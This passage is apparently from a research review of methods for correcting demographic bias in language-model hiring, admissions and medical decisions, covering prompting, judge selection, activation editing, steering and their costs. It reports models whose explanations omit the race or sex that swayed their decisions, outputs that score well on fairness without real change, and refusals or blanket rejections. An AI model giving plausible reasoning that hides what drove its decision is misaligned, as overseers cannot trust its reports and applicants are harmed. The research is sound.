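Picking the best of eight candidate words made all three small models slightly worse. Raheem attributes this to the models proposing nearly the same word every time, which left the judge without a real choice. That would explain why the models didn't improve, but not why they got worse. Llama's fluency rating also fell. A judge with consistent ratings could have avoided both declines by keeping the model's ordinary word, so either that word was missing from the candidates or the judge's ratings varied between calls.

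Critique did far better, but the comparison favours it because the same judge guides the revisions and gives the final score. Revision continues until the judge gives a fairness rating of at least 0.8 or five attempts have passed. The critic loop that Parziale and colleagues built also revises until the output passes its judge. In the test of longer text, which used only ten prompts, GPT-4o-mini's rating rose from 0.46 to about 0.65 with either critique or self-checking.

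### How the chooser's own bias enters

Selecting among several drafts can make a slight preference decide almost every output. Suppose a model drafting references for women calls the candidate "warm" in half its drafts, and the chooser slightly prefers those drafts. If the drafts are independent and otherwise equal, at least one of eight will use the word 99.6% of the time (1 − 0.5⁸), and the chooser will pick one that does. The correction would then raise the stereotype's frequency from 50% to 99.6%.

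One of Raheem's examples shows a preference of this sort. The prompt describes nurses looking to a new lead surgeon, and the model continues the sentence. The judge rated a continuation with "him" at 0.30 for fairness and continuations with "her" or "them" at 1.00. Although "her" does counter the stereotype in a single sentence, a system that always chose "her" for surgeons would have reversed the bias, and a judge that reads one text at a time would still give it full marks.

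*BiasFilter* used GPT-4 both to pick the most and least biased responses for the training pairs and to grade the final texts. If GPT-4 mistakes blandness for fairness, the reward model learns to prefer bland text, and GPT-4 then grades that text highly. Human annotators checked the training pairs, which offers some protection. Cheng and colleagues also used a separate classifier that rates how favourably a text presents a group. For Llama 3 8B on the continuation task, the classifier's average rating rose only from 0.42 to 0.45, and for race it fell from 0.47 to 0.45.

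Raheem acknowledges the risk of "performative fairness", where text scores well but the model's associations stay the same. The study had no human raters to check for this. Using a different model as the final grader would remove the most obvious circularity.

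## Do the corrections hold in realistic use, and does editing internal activations do better?

Fairness instructions have worked best on short, simple prompts. An employer's prompt usually contains more, such as a description of the company and instructions on how selective to be. These ordinary details can change a model's decisions, much as a manager's recommendation can in FairStress. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tests whether fairness instructions still work in such prompts, and whether editing a model's activations works better.

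### When the prompt describes a real company

They took 111 real information technology résumés, varied the candidate's name and pronouns, and asked models whether to offer an interview. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and four open-weight Gemma and Mistral models with 12 to 27 billion parameters. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, and most of the published figures are averages across all four instructions.

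With little besides the résumé and the instruction, interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by about 2 percentage points or less. Adding the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from Meta's public careers page raised the gap for Mistral Small 24B from 2 points to 11 and produced gaps of 6 to 9 points in the three commercial models. Across all the tests, average gaps reached 12 points, and gaps under single instructions reached 15. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The gaps between the sexes were generally smaller.

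Small changes to the prompt had unpredictable effects. When the commercial models had to write a short explanation before answering, the racial gap under Meta's description disappeared. It came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. So an employer who finds no bias with one version of a prompt can't assume the next version is fair.

The prompts were still simpler than real ones. They contained no detailed job descriptions, and the résumés came from a single industry.

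Instructions can also increase bias, or make a model give nearly everyone the same decision. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) had two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, decide on made-up job and university applications. Their bias score is 0 if each application gets the same decision under Asian, Black, Latino and White names, and 50 if the decisions always split two against two. Telling Gemma not to discriminate raised its score in hiring from 8.6 to 20.3. Telling it that race was "very" unimportant to the decision lowered the score to 0, but only because Gemma then rejected everyone. Most of the instructions made Llama accept nearly everyone.

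A debiasing instruction can also shift a model's answers against a stereotype that they didn't already favor. On BBQ's ambiguous questions about disability, Llama 2 7B's answers leaned slightly against the stereotype without an instruction, scoring −1.7 on a scale from −100 to 100. When Xiao and colleagues added one, the score moved to −9.3.

### Explanations that never mention race or sex

The models' written reasoning gave no sign of the bias. For prompts under which interview rates differed significantly, Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for relevant keywords and had GPT-4o review them. They found none that mentioned race or sex.

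In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet recommended interviews for Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. For 63 résumés, its decision changed with the candidate's identity, but that identity never came up in its longer reasoning. One of these résumés described about 20 years of experience, mostly in military IT. Claude judged the skills transferable and recommended an interview when the name was Tamika Williams, but counted the military background against the candidate and recommended rejection when the name was Todd Baker.

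Some of the 63 decisions may have changed by chance, in which case there was no bias to report in the reasoning. But the overall gap was significant, so the candidates' identities must have influenced some of the decisions. Each explanation sounds reasonable on its own, so even a human reviewer would probably miss the bias.

### What caused the direction of the bias?

Karvonen and Marks tested whether the gaps came from Meta's text, which includes a passage about hiring people from all backgrounds. They deleted everything in it about diversity, and the gaps stayed about the same size. Text from the software company Palantir also produced gaps in the same direction.

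The instructions against bias may contribute to the gap by drawing attention to discrimination. Every prompt contained one, so the experiment can't rule this out. But they can't be the whole cause, because the same instructions left almost no gap when the company details were missing. One of the four instructions even forbade discrimination in favour of historically disadvantaged groups.

Another explanation is that developers overcorrected when training their models not to discriminate against women and Black people. This would fit the change that Gao and colleagues found between OpenAI's older and newer models. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models*, an article from the University of Pennsylvania's business school, reports experiments in which models rated women and people of colour above white men with identical qualifications. The article also points to training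 or alignment as the cause, because the disparities persisted across different prompts.

The main training text could have a similar effect if its writers tend to favour helping disadvantaged groups. Or a model may be predicting how a screening tool at a particular company would behave. That would explain why company details matter, but not why a demand for the top 10% of candidates can have the same effect.

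The prompt may also determine whether a tendency from training appears. Rozado describes a study in which models preferred female-named candidates when comparing two résumés, but treated men and women almost equally when judging one résumé at a time. Running the same realistic prompts on a model before and after its developers refined it would test the training explanation directly. Outsiders could do this when developers publish the weights of both versions.

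Models differ in which groups they favour. In Nguyen and Tan's tests, Gemma 2B favoured White and Asian names, and Llama 3.2 3B favoured Asian and Latino ones.

### Colleges, dialect and writing style

Deleting or swapping a name leaves other cues in place. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from their résumés and added membership of a college's alumni technology network. The colleges were Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly white and in the same cities. With Meta's description in the prompt, the open-weight models favoured candidates from the Black colleges. In this test and a selective one about General Motors, the gaps reached 7.6 points.

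The internal correction described below shrank the gap between colleges, even though Karvonen and Marks built it from unrelated scenarios that signalled race in other ways. This is the best evidence that the college gap reflects race rather than prestige.

Van Koevering and Field cite earlier studies in which models gave stereotyped or incorrect answers to prompts in African American English. Dialect cues are spread through the whole text, but a tester can still compare two versions of the same sentence. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) does this for six open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters, using pairs of sentences in African American and standard American English. One of its tasks is to label a sentence as positive, negative or neutral, and the label should not depend on the dialect.

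Van Koevering and Field found that writing style, an even subtler cue, changed the drafts that users got, while sign-off names did not. Human raters judged that 57 of 60 requests rewritten in a different style still asked for the same thing as the original.

The models might just have been copying the style of the request. Van Koevering and Field doubt this, partly because the complexity of a request explained at most 34% of the variation in the complexity of the reply. That is weak evidence, because copying could still account for the average difference between the two styles even if other factors caused most of the variation. Their politeness result is more convincing. Requests in the style associated with women contained at least seven times as many polite expressions, yet the replies were no more polite.

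A simple classifier using Llama 3.2 3B's activations distinguished the two styles 98.8% of the time but identified the sex suggested by the sign-off name only 71.7% of the time. Because style was much easier to detect than the sex suggested by the name, it is a natural target for internal correction. However, when the researchers shifted the activations along the direction for style, the text stayed coherent only within a narrow range of settings.

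### Does bias grow when models act as agents?

An agent is a model that takes actions, often over several steps, instead of only answering a question. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether working as an agent makes a model's bias worse. It collected 7,909 decisions on hiring, lending and medical triage from three Anthropic models and Llama 3.1 8B, changing only a name that suggested one of six combinations of race and sex. Depending on the setup, the model had to decide directly, reason first, imagine a debate between an advocate and a sceptic, or decide whether to request more information.

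Of the 34 combinations of model, field and condition, four showed a reliable difference between groups, all in hiring. White men's names scored lowest in all four. The highest and lowest group averages differed by only 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100, but that can affect borderline decisions. When Sonnet decided directly, it advanced 50% of the white men and 65% of the Black women, a difference of seven decisions out of 48 per group.

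The bias did not grow steadily as the conditions became more like agent work, but this is weak evidence about real agents because every condition was a single call to the model. A model that requested more information received none and still produced a decision. Morla and colleagues also cite a credit-scoring simulation in which a group of agents produced bias that no single agent accounted for. Their own benchmark could not detect such an effect.

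An earlier draft of *AgentFairBench* had reported a much larger disparity. The spread between the highest and lowest of the six groups was about 2.4 times the difference between two identical runs. But six random scores naturally spread further apart than two. If the scores follow a normal distribution and names have no effect, the expected ratio is:

2.534 / 1.128 ≈ 2.25

Almost all of the apparent bias was therefore an artefact, and the revised paper withdraws the claim. A tester who compares several groups needs a noise measure based on the same number of runs.

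### Moving activations to a neutral point

Internal corrections are meant to stop the model from using information about a person's group, wherever in the prompt it came from. At each layer, the model represents a token as a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. If the average point for Black candidates differs from the average point for white candidates, the line between the two gives a direction that tracks race.

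Karvonen and Marks used a technique called affine concept editing, which works as follows:

1. Run the model on sample texts about Black and white people, and average the activations for each group at each layer.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its usual spread, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction u.
3. Measure where the two averages lie along u, and take the midpoint, b.
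4. When the model reads a real résumé, move every activation v to that midpoint:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Suppose the averages along u are 6 for white candidates and 2 for Black candidates, so b = 4. If two résumés produce activations at 5.5 and 2.5 along u, the edit moves both to 4 and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. The researchers did the same for sex and applied both edits to every token at every layer.

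A simpler edit moved the activations to 0 instead of 4. It worked for two models but left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers, presumably because 0 was far from their usual activations.

Affine editing reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most tests and under 2.5 points in all, including those with selective hiring and college cues. The correction generalised well, since the sample texts were short invented scenarios from Tamkin and colleagues, quite unlike the résumés and company descriptions. Some bias can remain because the edit removes only what lies along one direction for each attribute.

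Editing activations can narrow the gap between groups and still change how many candidates the model accepts overall. Under one realistic prompt, the edit raised Gemma 3 12B's overall acceptance rate from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to the correction of bias, but this one looks too large for that. Accepting white candidates at the same rate as Black candidates would close a 12-point gap but raise the overall rate by only 6 points. Closing an equally large gap between the sexes would add another 6. The edit probably also made the model accept more candidates from every group, and an employer would have to correct for that.

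### Perturbing activations until groups are even

FairMed, the method in *Fairness Mediator*, changes a language model's activations with a technique from adversarial attacks, in which an attacker makes many small changes to an image until a classifier mislabels it. Xiao and colleagues instead change the model's activations until those activations no longer indicate one social group more than another.

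The researchers first had ChatGPT write sentences that link a stereotype to a group, then cut each one off just before the group's name, as in "The violence was carried out by a". They ran these through the language model and recorded its activations and the probability it gave each group as the next word. At each layer, they trained a small network, called a prober, to predict those probabilities from the activations.

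When the model answers a real question, FairMed uses the probers at the 9 to 11 layers where they work best. If a prober gives n groups the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, FairMed adjusts the activations to reduce:

D = Σ pᵢ × log(n × pᵢ)

D is zero when all groups are equally likely. The process stops when D falls below 0.03 or after 20 steps. For two groups, 0.03 corresponds to a split of about 62% to 38%, so the result can still be somewhat uneven. FairMed also limits how much each number can change, but to a generous 3 to 9 times the layer's standard deviation.

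On Llama 3 8B, FairMed reduced the bias score for ambiguous BBQ questions about age from 24.1 to 1.8, and for those about physical appearance from 26.9 to 3.8. Xiao and colleagues tuned the correction's strength on a tenth of the questions in each category, so the test was not fully independent of the tuning.

Equal probabilities are also the wrong goal when the text gives the answer. If a passage makes clear that the boy is good at maths, the correct answer to "Who is good at maths?" is "the boy", even though it fits the stereotype. Xiao and colleagues found that FairMed sometimes pushed the model to answer "the girl" instead, and they blame this over-correction for a loss of accuracy on BBQ.

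### Steering only when a detector finds bias

Changing every answer risks spoiling those that were already fair. *FairSteer* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a simple classifier to predict from the activations whether the model is about to give a biased answer, and intervenes only when the classifier predicts one.

The correction itself comes from 110 BBQ questions. Each appears twice, once with the stereotypical answer and once with "not enough information". The average difference between the two sets of activations is the steering vector s, and when the detector finds bias, the method adds it to the activation a at one middle layer:

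a′ = a + s

Affine editing moves activations to a fixed point, whereas this method moves them a fixed distance from where they started. The table gives results for three of the six models tested. A BBQ bias score of 0 is best, and a CrowS-Pairs score of 50 means no preference for the stereotypical sentence.

| Model | BBQ accuracy (%) | BBQ bias, ambiguous | BBQ bias, disambiguated | CrowS-Pairs |
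|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 48.6 → 74.0 | 5.9 → −0.8 | 2.9 → 0.8 | 70.9 → 69.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.0 → 90.2 | 13.6 → 1.5 | 2.5 → 2.2 | 67.8 → 66.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.2 → 73.4 | 10.3 → 3.8 | 5.2 → 5.0 | 71.5 → 71.1 |

The large improvements are on BBQ, which Li and colleagues also used to train the detector, compute the vector and choose the layer. On CrowS-Pairs, which they did not use for any of these steps, scores fell by only 0.4 to 1.5 points across the six models.

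The vector may mainly encourage the model to answer "not enough information", since that is the difference between the two versions of each question. The small changes in disambiguated bias for Llama 3 and Mistral fit this explanation. But it can't fully explain the results, because a model that always gave that answer would get only half of BBQ right, and Llama 3 reached 90%.

A steering vector that works on average can also fail on individual inputs. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites evidence that a vector can have little effect on some inputs, or even the opposite of the intended effect.

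### When the layout of the prompt changes

Nguyen and Tan give the clearest example of an internal correction that failed to generalise. They looked for a "race subspace", a set of 500 directions rather than a single one, among the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma 2B's activations. They wanted a subspace where copying its contents from one applicant to another would change the decision just as swapping the names would. The best subspace predicted the effect of a name swap 85% of the time for university admissions and 84% for hiring.

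They then replaced each applicant's values in the subspace with the average over all races. This cut Gemma's bias score by 57% in admissions and 38% in hiring. But the same kind of correction failed when they presented the admissions profiles as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph. The table shows the percentage of applicants Gemma accepted.

| Format | Correction | Asian | Black | Latino | White | Bias score |
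|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | None | 58.0 | 49.8 | 51.8 | 62.0 | 13.5 |
| Paragraph | Race averaged | 59.5 | 62.8 | 61.8 | 57.5 | 5.8 |
| List | None | 42.0 | 37.3 | 40.3 | 44.3 | 9.5 |
| List | Race averaged | 1.3 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3.1 |

The correction reduced the bias score even more on the list, by 67%, but the model had started rejecting almost everyone. On paragraphs, the correction overcorrected, turning a 12-point advantage for White over Black applicants into a 5-point disadvantage.

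The correction transferred from admissions to hiring, where it reduced the score from 7.3 to 2.7 with little change in the acceptance rate. It also reduced the score when the profile stated race outright, but in that case using the subspace had no clear advantage over averaging the entire activation. The results for Llama 3.2 3B were generally weaker: the correction reduced the score by 32% in admissions and did not work in hiring.

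Karvonen and Marks knew of this failure and chose sample texts unlike their résumés partly to see whether it would recur. Their correction may have generalised better because their models were about five to ten times larger than Nguyen and Tan's and may represent race more consistently. Another possible reason is that it changed only one direction per attribute, whereas Nguyen and Tan replaced about a quarter of the dimensions at one layer. No experiment has separated these explanations, so anyone using such a correction should test it again after changing a prompt's layout, and check acceptance rates as well as the gaps between groups.

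### Who can edit activations?

Editing activations requires access to the model's weights, so a recruiter who sends résumés to a commercial service can't do it, even if the service runs an open-weight model. For the same reason, Karvonen and Marks could test affine editing only on the Gemma and Mistral models. The vendors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini could try it on their own models, but to confirm that it had been done, a customer would have to trust the vendor or look for changes in the output.

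Users also need suitable examples, and the number varies widely. The FairSteer vector came from 110 pairs, while *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* used 7,000 sentence pairs to find a direction for dialect. *Trajectory-Guided Steering* (2026), which compares methods for medical classification, had to set aside 30% of its documents to train FairSteer. Directions found in one model don't carry over to another, so users have to repeat the work for each new model.

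The same access would also let someone introduce bias. Nguyen and Tan warn that a person who can find a race subspace could use it to manipulate decisions.

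## What do the corrections cost in accuracy, information and computing?

A correction can turn right answers into wrong ones, hide facts needed to answer correctly, or require several model calls instead of one. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable under certain definitions of fairness, but under others a correction can raise accuracy.

### When fairness has to cost accuracy

Suppose a college wants to admit applicants who will pass its course and has a model that predicts this perfectly. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants, of whom 50 in A and 30 in B would pass. Admitting exactly these people causes no errors but leaves a 20-point gap in positive predictions between the groups. The college could close the gap by admitting 40 from each group. It would then turn away 10 people in A who would have passed and admit 10 in B who would fail, so it would be wrong about 20 of the 200 applicants,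 or 10%.

No other equal rate does better. If the college admits a share s of each group, the smallest possible share of errors is:

½ × (|0.5 − s| + |s − 0.3|) ≥ ½ × 0.2 = 0.1

For two groups of equal size, the minimum loss of accuracy is half the difference in base rates. Requiring equal error rates doesn't reduce accuracy at this college, because a perfect model already has them. Requiring a flip rate of zero doesn't reduce it either if the protected attribute has no bearing on who will pass.

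Real models make errors, often more for one group than another. Suppose a model is right about 90% of group A and 80% of group B, both for people who would pass and for people who would fail. A user who can't make the model more accurate for group B could still equalise the error rates by reversing a random 12.5% of its answers for group A. This would lower accuracy for group A to 80% without helping anyone in group B. Removing the cause of the extra errors in group B could close the same gap and raise accuracy. FairSteer, for example, made several models more accurate on BBQ while lowering their bias scores.

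### When the labels are biased

Accuracy is the share of a model's answers that match recorded outcomes, and those records may be biased too. Suppose 40 of 100 people reoffend in each of two neighbourhoods, but police re-arrest 36 of them in the first and only 24 in the second. A model that identifies all 80 reoffenders and nobody else makes no mistakes, but its answers would disagree with the arrest records for 20 of the 200 people, so its measured accuracy would be 90%.

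A model that predicts the arrests exactly would score 100% on the same test while missing 20 reoffenders. Replacing it with the model that predicts reoffending perfectly would lower measured accuracy by 10 points, even though true accuracy would rise by 10 points. A correction could also make a model worse at predicting behaviour but better at matching the arrest records. Every accuracy figure from COMPAS has this weakness, because its labels are arrests.

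### What reversing answers costs

The reversal rule changes an answer when too few altered copies of the record agree with it. Let f be the share of answers it reverses and a the share of those that were right beforehand. It breaks f × a of the answers and repairs f × (1 − a), so accuracy changes by:

f(1 − a) − fa = f(1 − 2a)

Suppose the rule reverses 20% of answers. If half of those answers were originally right, accuracy does not change. If 80% of them were right, accuracy falls by 12 points.

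Gregio and colleagues report that Llama 3 8B's accuracy on COMPAS was 0.66 before the correction and 0.64 to 0.68 after it, depending on the threshold. Precision rose from 0.65 to between 0.67 and 0.71. They take this as evidence that the method does not harm the model's predictions.

The formula suggests that the rule introduced new errors, which the overall accuracy figure hides because the rule also corrected a similar number of old ones. Averaged over the eight prompts, the gap in positive predictions narrowed by 16.5 points, which requires reversing at least 8% of the answers. If the rule reversed 8% and accuracy changed by no more than 2 points either way, the model had been right on roughly 38% to 62% of the reversed answers. If it reversed more, the range is closer to 50%. Among 1,000 defendants, the rule would therefore have changed at least 80 predictions, about half of which may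 have been right before the change.

Llama also had little accuracy to lose. About 45% of the people in ProPublica's file reoffended, so predicting "will not reoffend" for everyone would be right about 55% of the time. Reversing a random 8% of a model's answers lowers its accuracy by only 2.6 points if it starts at 66%, but by 6.4 points if it starts at 90%. Gregio and colleagues did not test a stronger model. Such a model might give inconsistent answers less often, and mainly where it is wrong, which would reduce the loss.

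The effect of the threshold is also puzzling, because accuracy was lowest at low thresholds and rose as the threshold increased. A low threshold reverses only answers that most of the copies contradict, which should be the least reliable ones. The differences are small and, with no error bars, could be due to chance, but they do not support the idea that inconsistency identifies wrong answers.

Llama's original gap in positive predictions between Black and white defendants was 25.1 points, about twice the 12-point difference in their recorded reoffending. Most of the narrowing therefore removed an exaggeration of that difference, which need not reduce accuracy.

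### What the experiments measured

The table lists the main results on accuracy and usefulness. Researchers use MMLU, an exam of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, to check whether a change has damaged a model's general abilities.

| Method and source | Models | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal (Gregio and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B | Accuracy in predicting re-arrest | −2 to +2 points |
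| Out-of-context prompting (Cotta and Maddison) | GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo, Llama 3 70B | F1 score | Average change within 0.05, worst case 0.10 |
| Fairness instructions (Cotta and Maddison) | The same three | F1 score | Larger and more variable losses |
| Fairness instructions (Tamkin and colleagues) | Claude 2.0 | Correlation with the original decisions | About 0.92 for the two best |
| *COFT* | Llama 2 13B | Accuracy on four tests of maths, science and common sense | −0.1 to −0.4 points |
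| Affine editing (Karvonen and Marks) | Four Gemma and Mistral models | MMLU accuracy | −0.10 to −3.71 points |
| FairMed (Xiao and colleagues) | Llama 2 and Llama 3 models | Accuracy on BBQ and MMLU | −3.63 points on BBQ, none on MMLU |

These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the models, tasks and measures differ. For example, a change of 0.05 in F1 on toxic comments can't be converted into points on a science exam. Several of the tests also measure little of what matters for the corrected task. Karvonen and Marks corrected hiring decisions, but MMLU doesn't measure whether the corrected models still picked the best candidates, and the résumés in their study have no right answers to check against.

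The MMLU results for FairMed are suspicious because the corrected models scored the same as the originals, to two decimal places, in all four subject areas. Xiao and colleagues credit a rule that stops the correction early when the activations aren't biased towards any group. If so, the correction was barely active on these questions, and the test shows only that it doesn't affect unrelated tasks. Accuracy fell on BBQ, where the correction was active. That loss may understate the risk for better models. When the researchers varied the strength of the correction, the corrected Llama 2 7B reached at most 37.72% on questions about age, only slightly above the 33% expected from guessing among three options.

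*COFT*'s tests have a similar limitation, since a maths problem rarely depends on anyone's race or religion. The paper describes the losses as within 0.2 points, but its table shows a drop of 0.4 on maths problems, from 47.9% to 47.5%. Llama 2 13B's quality scores for summaries and long answers fell by 0.6 points on each of three datasets.

The paper also compares several methods with the same model and task, which is rare. Llama 2 7B identified people's occupations from biographies with 84.1% accuracy without correction, 83.2% with COFT, 82.5% after a neutral rewrite and 79.4% with a form of activation steering. COFT also left the least bias. But the researchers were testing their own method, and they tuned the steering to remove as much bias as possible while losing no more than 5% of accuracy, so a loss near that limit is unsurprising.

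Even within one method, a stronger correction can reduce accuracy more. When COFT masked race and gender together on BBQ instead of one at a time, it removed more bias, but accuracy was 73.2% rather than 74.5%.

### Information that a correction removes

Protected attributes can help a model answer correctly. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women come to a clinic with the same symptom, and 80 of the men and 20 of the women have a serious disease. The clinic can test only 1,000 people. If it knows each patient's sex, it can test the men, who are at higher risk, and find 80 cases. If a correction hides sex and nothing else distinguishes the patients, the clinic has to choose at random and finds about 50 cases, 40 in men and 10 in women.

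Hiding sex therefore misses 30 more cases overall but finds 10 women whom the clinic would otherwise have missed. People may disagree about which outcome is fairer, but the flip rate is zero when sex is hidden and does not reflect the additional missed cases. Age and ancestry can matter in the same way. The likely causes of chest pain differ at 25 and at 75, and sickle cell disease is much more common among people with African ancestry.

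Cotta and Maddison accept that a patient's social history may properly affect a diagnosis when there is strong evidence that it directly caused the condition. But their prompt for hiding a patient's work makes no such exception. If a hospital used the prompt when checking patients for lung disease, the rewrite would delete a patient's 20 years around asbestos in a shipyard.

Masking can also make a text harder to follow. COFT gives the example "Maria parked. She bought coffee." With "Maria" masked, the reader has less reason to connect "she" with the person who parked. COFT suggests exempting essential words from masking, or adding a hint to the placeholder, such as "a holiday" in place of the name of a religion. Both remedies need someone who knows which details matter for the task.

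*Fairness through Difference Awareness* is about this kind of judgement. Difference awareness means treating groups differently when the facts or the context call for it. For example, only men have to register for the US military draft, so a model that gives the same answer for men and women is wrong. According to the paper, existing ways of reducing bias may backfire on such questions.

A tester can check for this with two sets of attribute swaps, one where the answer should stay the same and one where it should change. Suppose a correction raises the number of pairs a model handles correctly from 90 to 100 out of 100 in the first set, but lowers it from 80 to 40 out of 100 in the second. An ordinary swap test would show the flip rate falling from 10% to zero but would not detect the 40 new mistakes. The prompts that Demir and colleagues labelled by whether race or gender should matter could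 be used for this check.

### Refusals and uniform answers

A model that gives everyone the same answer has no gaps between groups, and its accuracy may not look much worse. On COMPAS, a model that predicted "will not reoffend" for every defendant would score only about 11 points below Llama 3 8B.

Corrections sometimes push models towards this unintentionally, as when Gemma 2B rejected all or nearly all applicants in Nguyen and Tan's tests. Refusals in free text have the same effect, since a model that declines to write references for anyone avoids giving any group a worse reference but also helps nobody.

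A demanding prompt can also hide bias by leaving almost no favourable answers to compare. When Karvonen and Marks told models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone, so the researchers used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that test.

The correlation that Tamkin and colleagues report makes uniform answers unlikely in their test, but a correlation stays the same when every score shifts equally. If an instruction lowered Claude 2.0's willingness to approve each loan by the same amount, the correlation would still be perfect, and many applicants could lose their loans. This is another reason to report the overall acceptance rate, along with the share of requests the model answered.

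### How many model calls does an answer take?

The table shows the number of calls for one answer. For methods that work token by token, it shows how many versions of the prompt the model processes at each step.

| Method | Calls per answer | Can they run at the same time? |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness instruction or added phrase | 1 | Not applicable |
| Reversal with eight versions | 8 or 9 | Yes |
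| Out-of-context prompting, one rewrite | 3 or 4 | No |
| Out-of-context prompting, three rewrites | 9 or 10 | Partly |
| Critic loop | About 2 per round | No |
| Self-debiasing | 1, plus 1 for each added sentence, at every token | Yes |
| COFT | 2 at every token | Yes |
| Affine editing | 1, with a little extra arithmetic | Not applicable |

Reversal takes nine calls if the original record is not one of the eight versions. The calls don't depend on one another, so running them at the same time takes hardly longer than running one, but it still uses the computing of all nine. Gregio and colleagues also tried 16 and 32 versions, which take two and four times as much computing.

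Out-of-context prompting uses a similar number of calls but far more computing, because the model generates a whole text in two of the three calls for each sample. The method needs one more call if the model has to predict the stratifying fact, such as the person's occupation.

If a hospital asks a yes-or-no question about a 500-token note, an ordinary call reads 500 tokens and writes one. Ignoring the instructions, and assuming the rewrites are as long as the original, out-of-context prompting reads about 5,000 tokens and writes about 3,000. Many vendors charge more for writing than for reading. If writing a token costs five times as much as reading one, the answer would cost about 40 times as much as an ordinary one and about five times as much as one from reversal. It would also be slow, because the two rewrites in each sample must be done in sequence, which would take 20 seconds at 50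 tokens per second.

Cotta and Maddison used only one sample for the clinical notes, because the notes were long, and only one for GPT-4-turbo.

The amount of computing a critic loop needs is hard to predict. If each round consists of one draft and one verdict, the loops that Parziale and colleagues tested averaged between about 3 and 8 model calls, but the longest took 288. *BiasFilter* has a firmer limit. With up to eight candidates, it may generate 4,096 tokens to return 512, and it also has to score the candidates.

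### Is the extra computing negligible?

Gregio and colleagues call the computation their method adds negligible but publish no timings. The claim is reasonable if the alternative is fine-tuning a model for a few thousand decisions. But the method needs at least eight times as much computation for each answer, and they note that using more versions increases this further.

*COFT* reports an overhead of under 11% in its summary. This is consistent with the main test, where Llama 2 13B slowed from 120.4 to 108.2 tokens per second. But the body of the paper gives a typical range of 10% to 25%, and the overhead was 20% to 38% in the test on race and gender. Processing a second prompt adds relatively little time because a graphics processor spends much of its time fetching the model's weights from memory, and it can use the same weights for both prompts. The overhead stayed near 11% when the researchers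 processed up to 16 texts at once. On a busier server, the second prompt could take up capacity that another user needs.

Timings also vary between papers for the same method. *COFT* reports that self-debiasing slowed Llama 2 13B by 6.9%. Xiao and colleagues found that it tripled the time for a BBQ question on the model's chat version, from 0.050 to 0.153 seconds. The first test measured continuous writing in batches and the second measured single short questions, and the software may also have differed. A paper's overhead figure is therefore a poor guide to the slowdown on another system.

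FairMed took 0.152 seconds per question, about three times as long as the uncorrected model. Xiao and colleagues rightly argue that users would hardly notice the extra tenth of a second, but an operator would need about three times the computing time. The fairness instruction they tested added no measurable delay.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* gives no timings for affine editing, but the method adds only a few simple operations at each layer, so it should need little extra computing. With the edits, Mistral Small 24B and Gemma 2 27B lost less than half a percentage point on MMLU, a test of general ability, while Gemma 3 12B fell from 73.2% to 69.5%.

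Retraining, by contrast, takes a lot of computing time at the start and adds little or none afterwards. Xiao and colleagues spent an average of 907.7 minutes fine-tuning a model on texts with swapped attributes, compared with 2.28 minutes preparing FairMed. If the fine-tuned model ran at its original speed, FairMed's extra tenth of a second per question would cancel out that saving after about 530,000 questions. In their test the fine-tuned model was slower than FairMed because they kept the new weights separate from the old ones, but merging them would normally remove that delay.

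A court or hospital with a few thousand cases a year would never reach that point, and even ten calls per case would cost little compared with the harm from one wrong decision. A chatbot with millions of users could reach it within a day. For uses with many requests and low stakes, the COFT paper suggests that a simple rewrite or a filter on the finished text may be cheaper and good enough.
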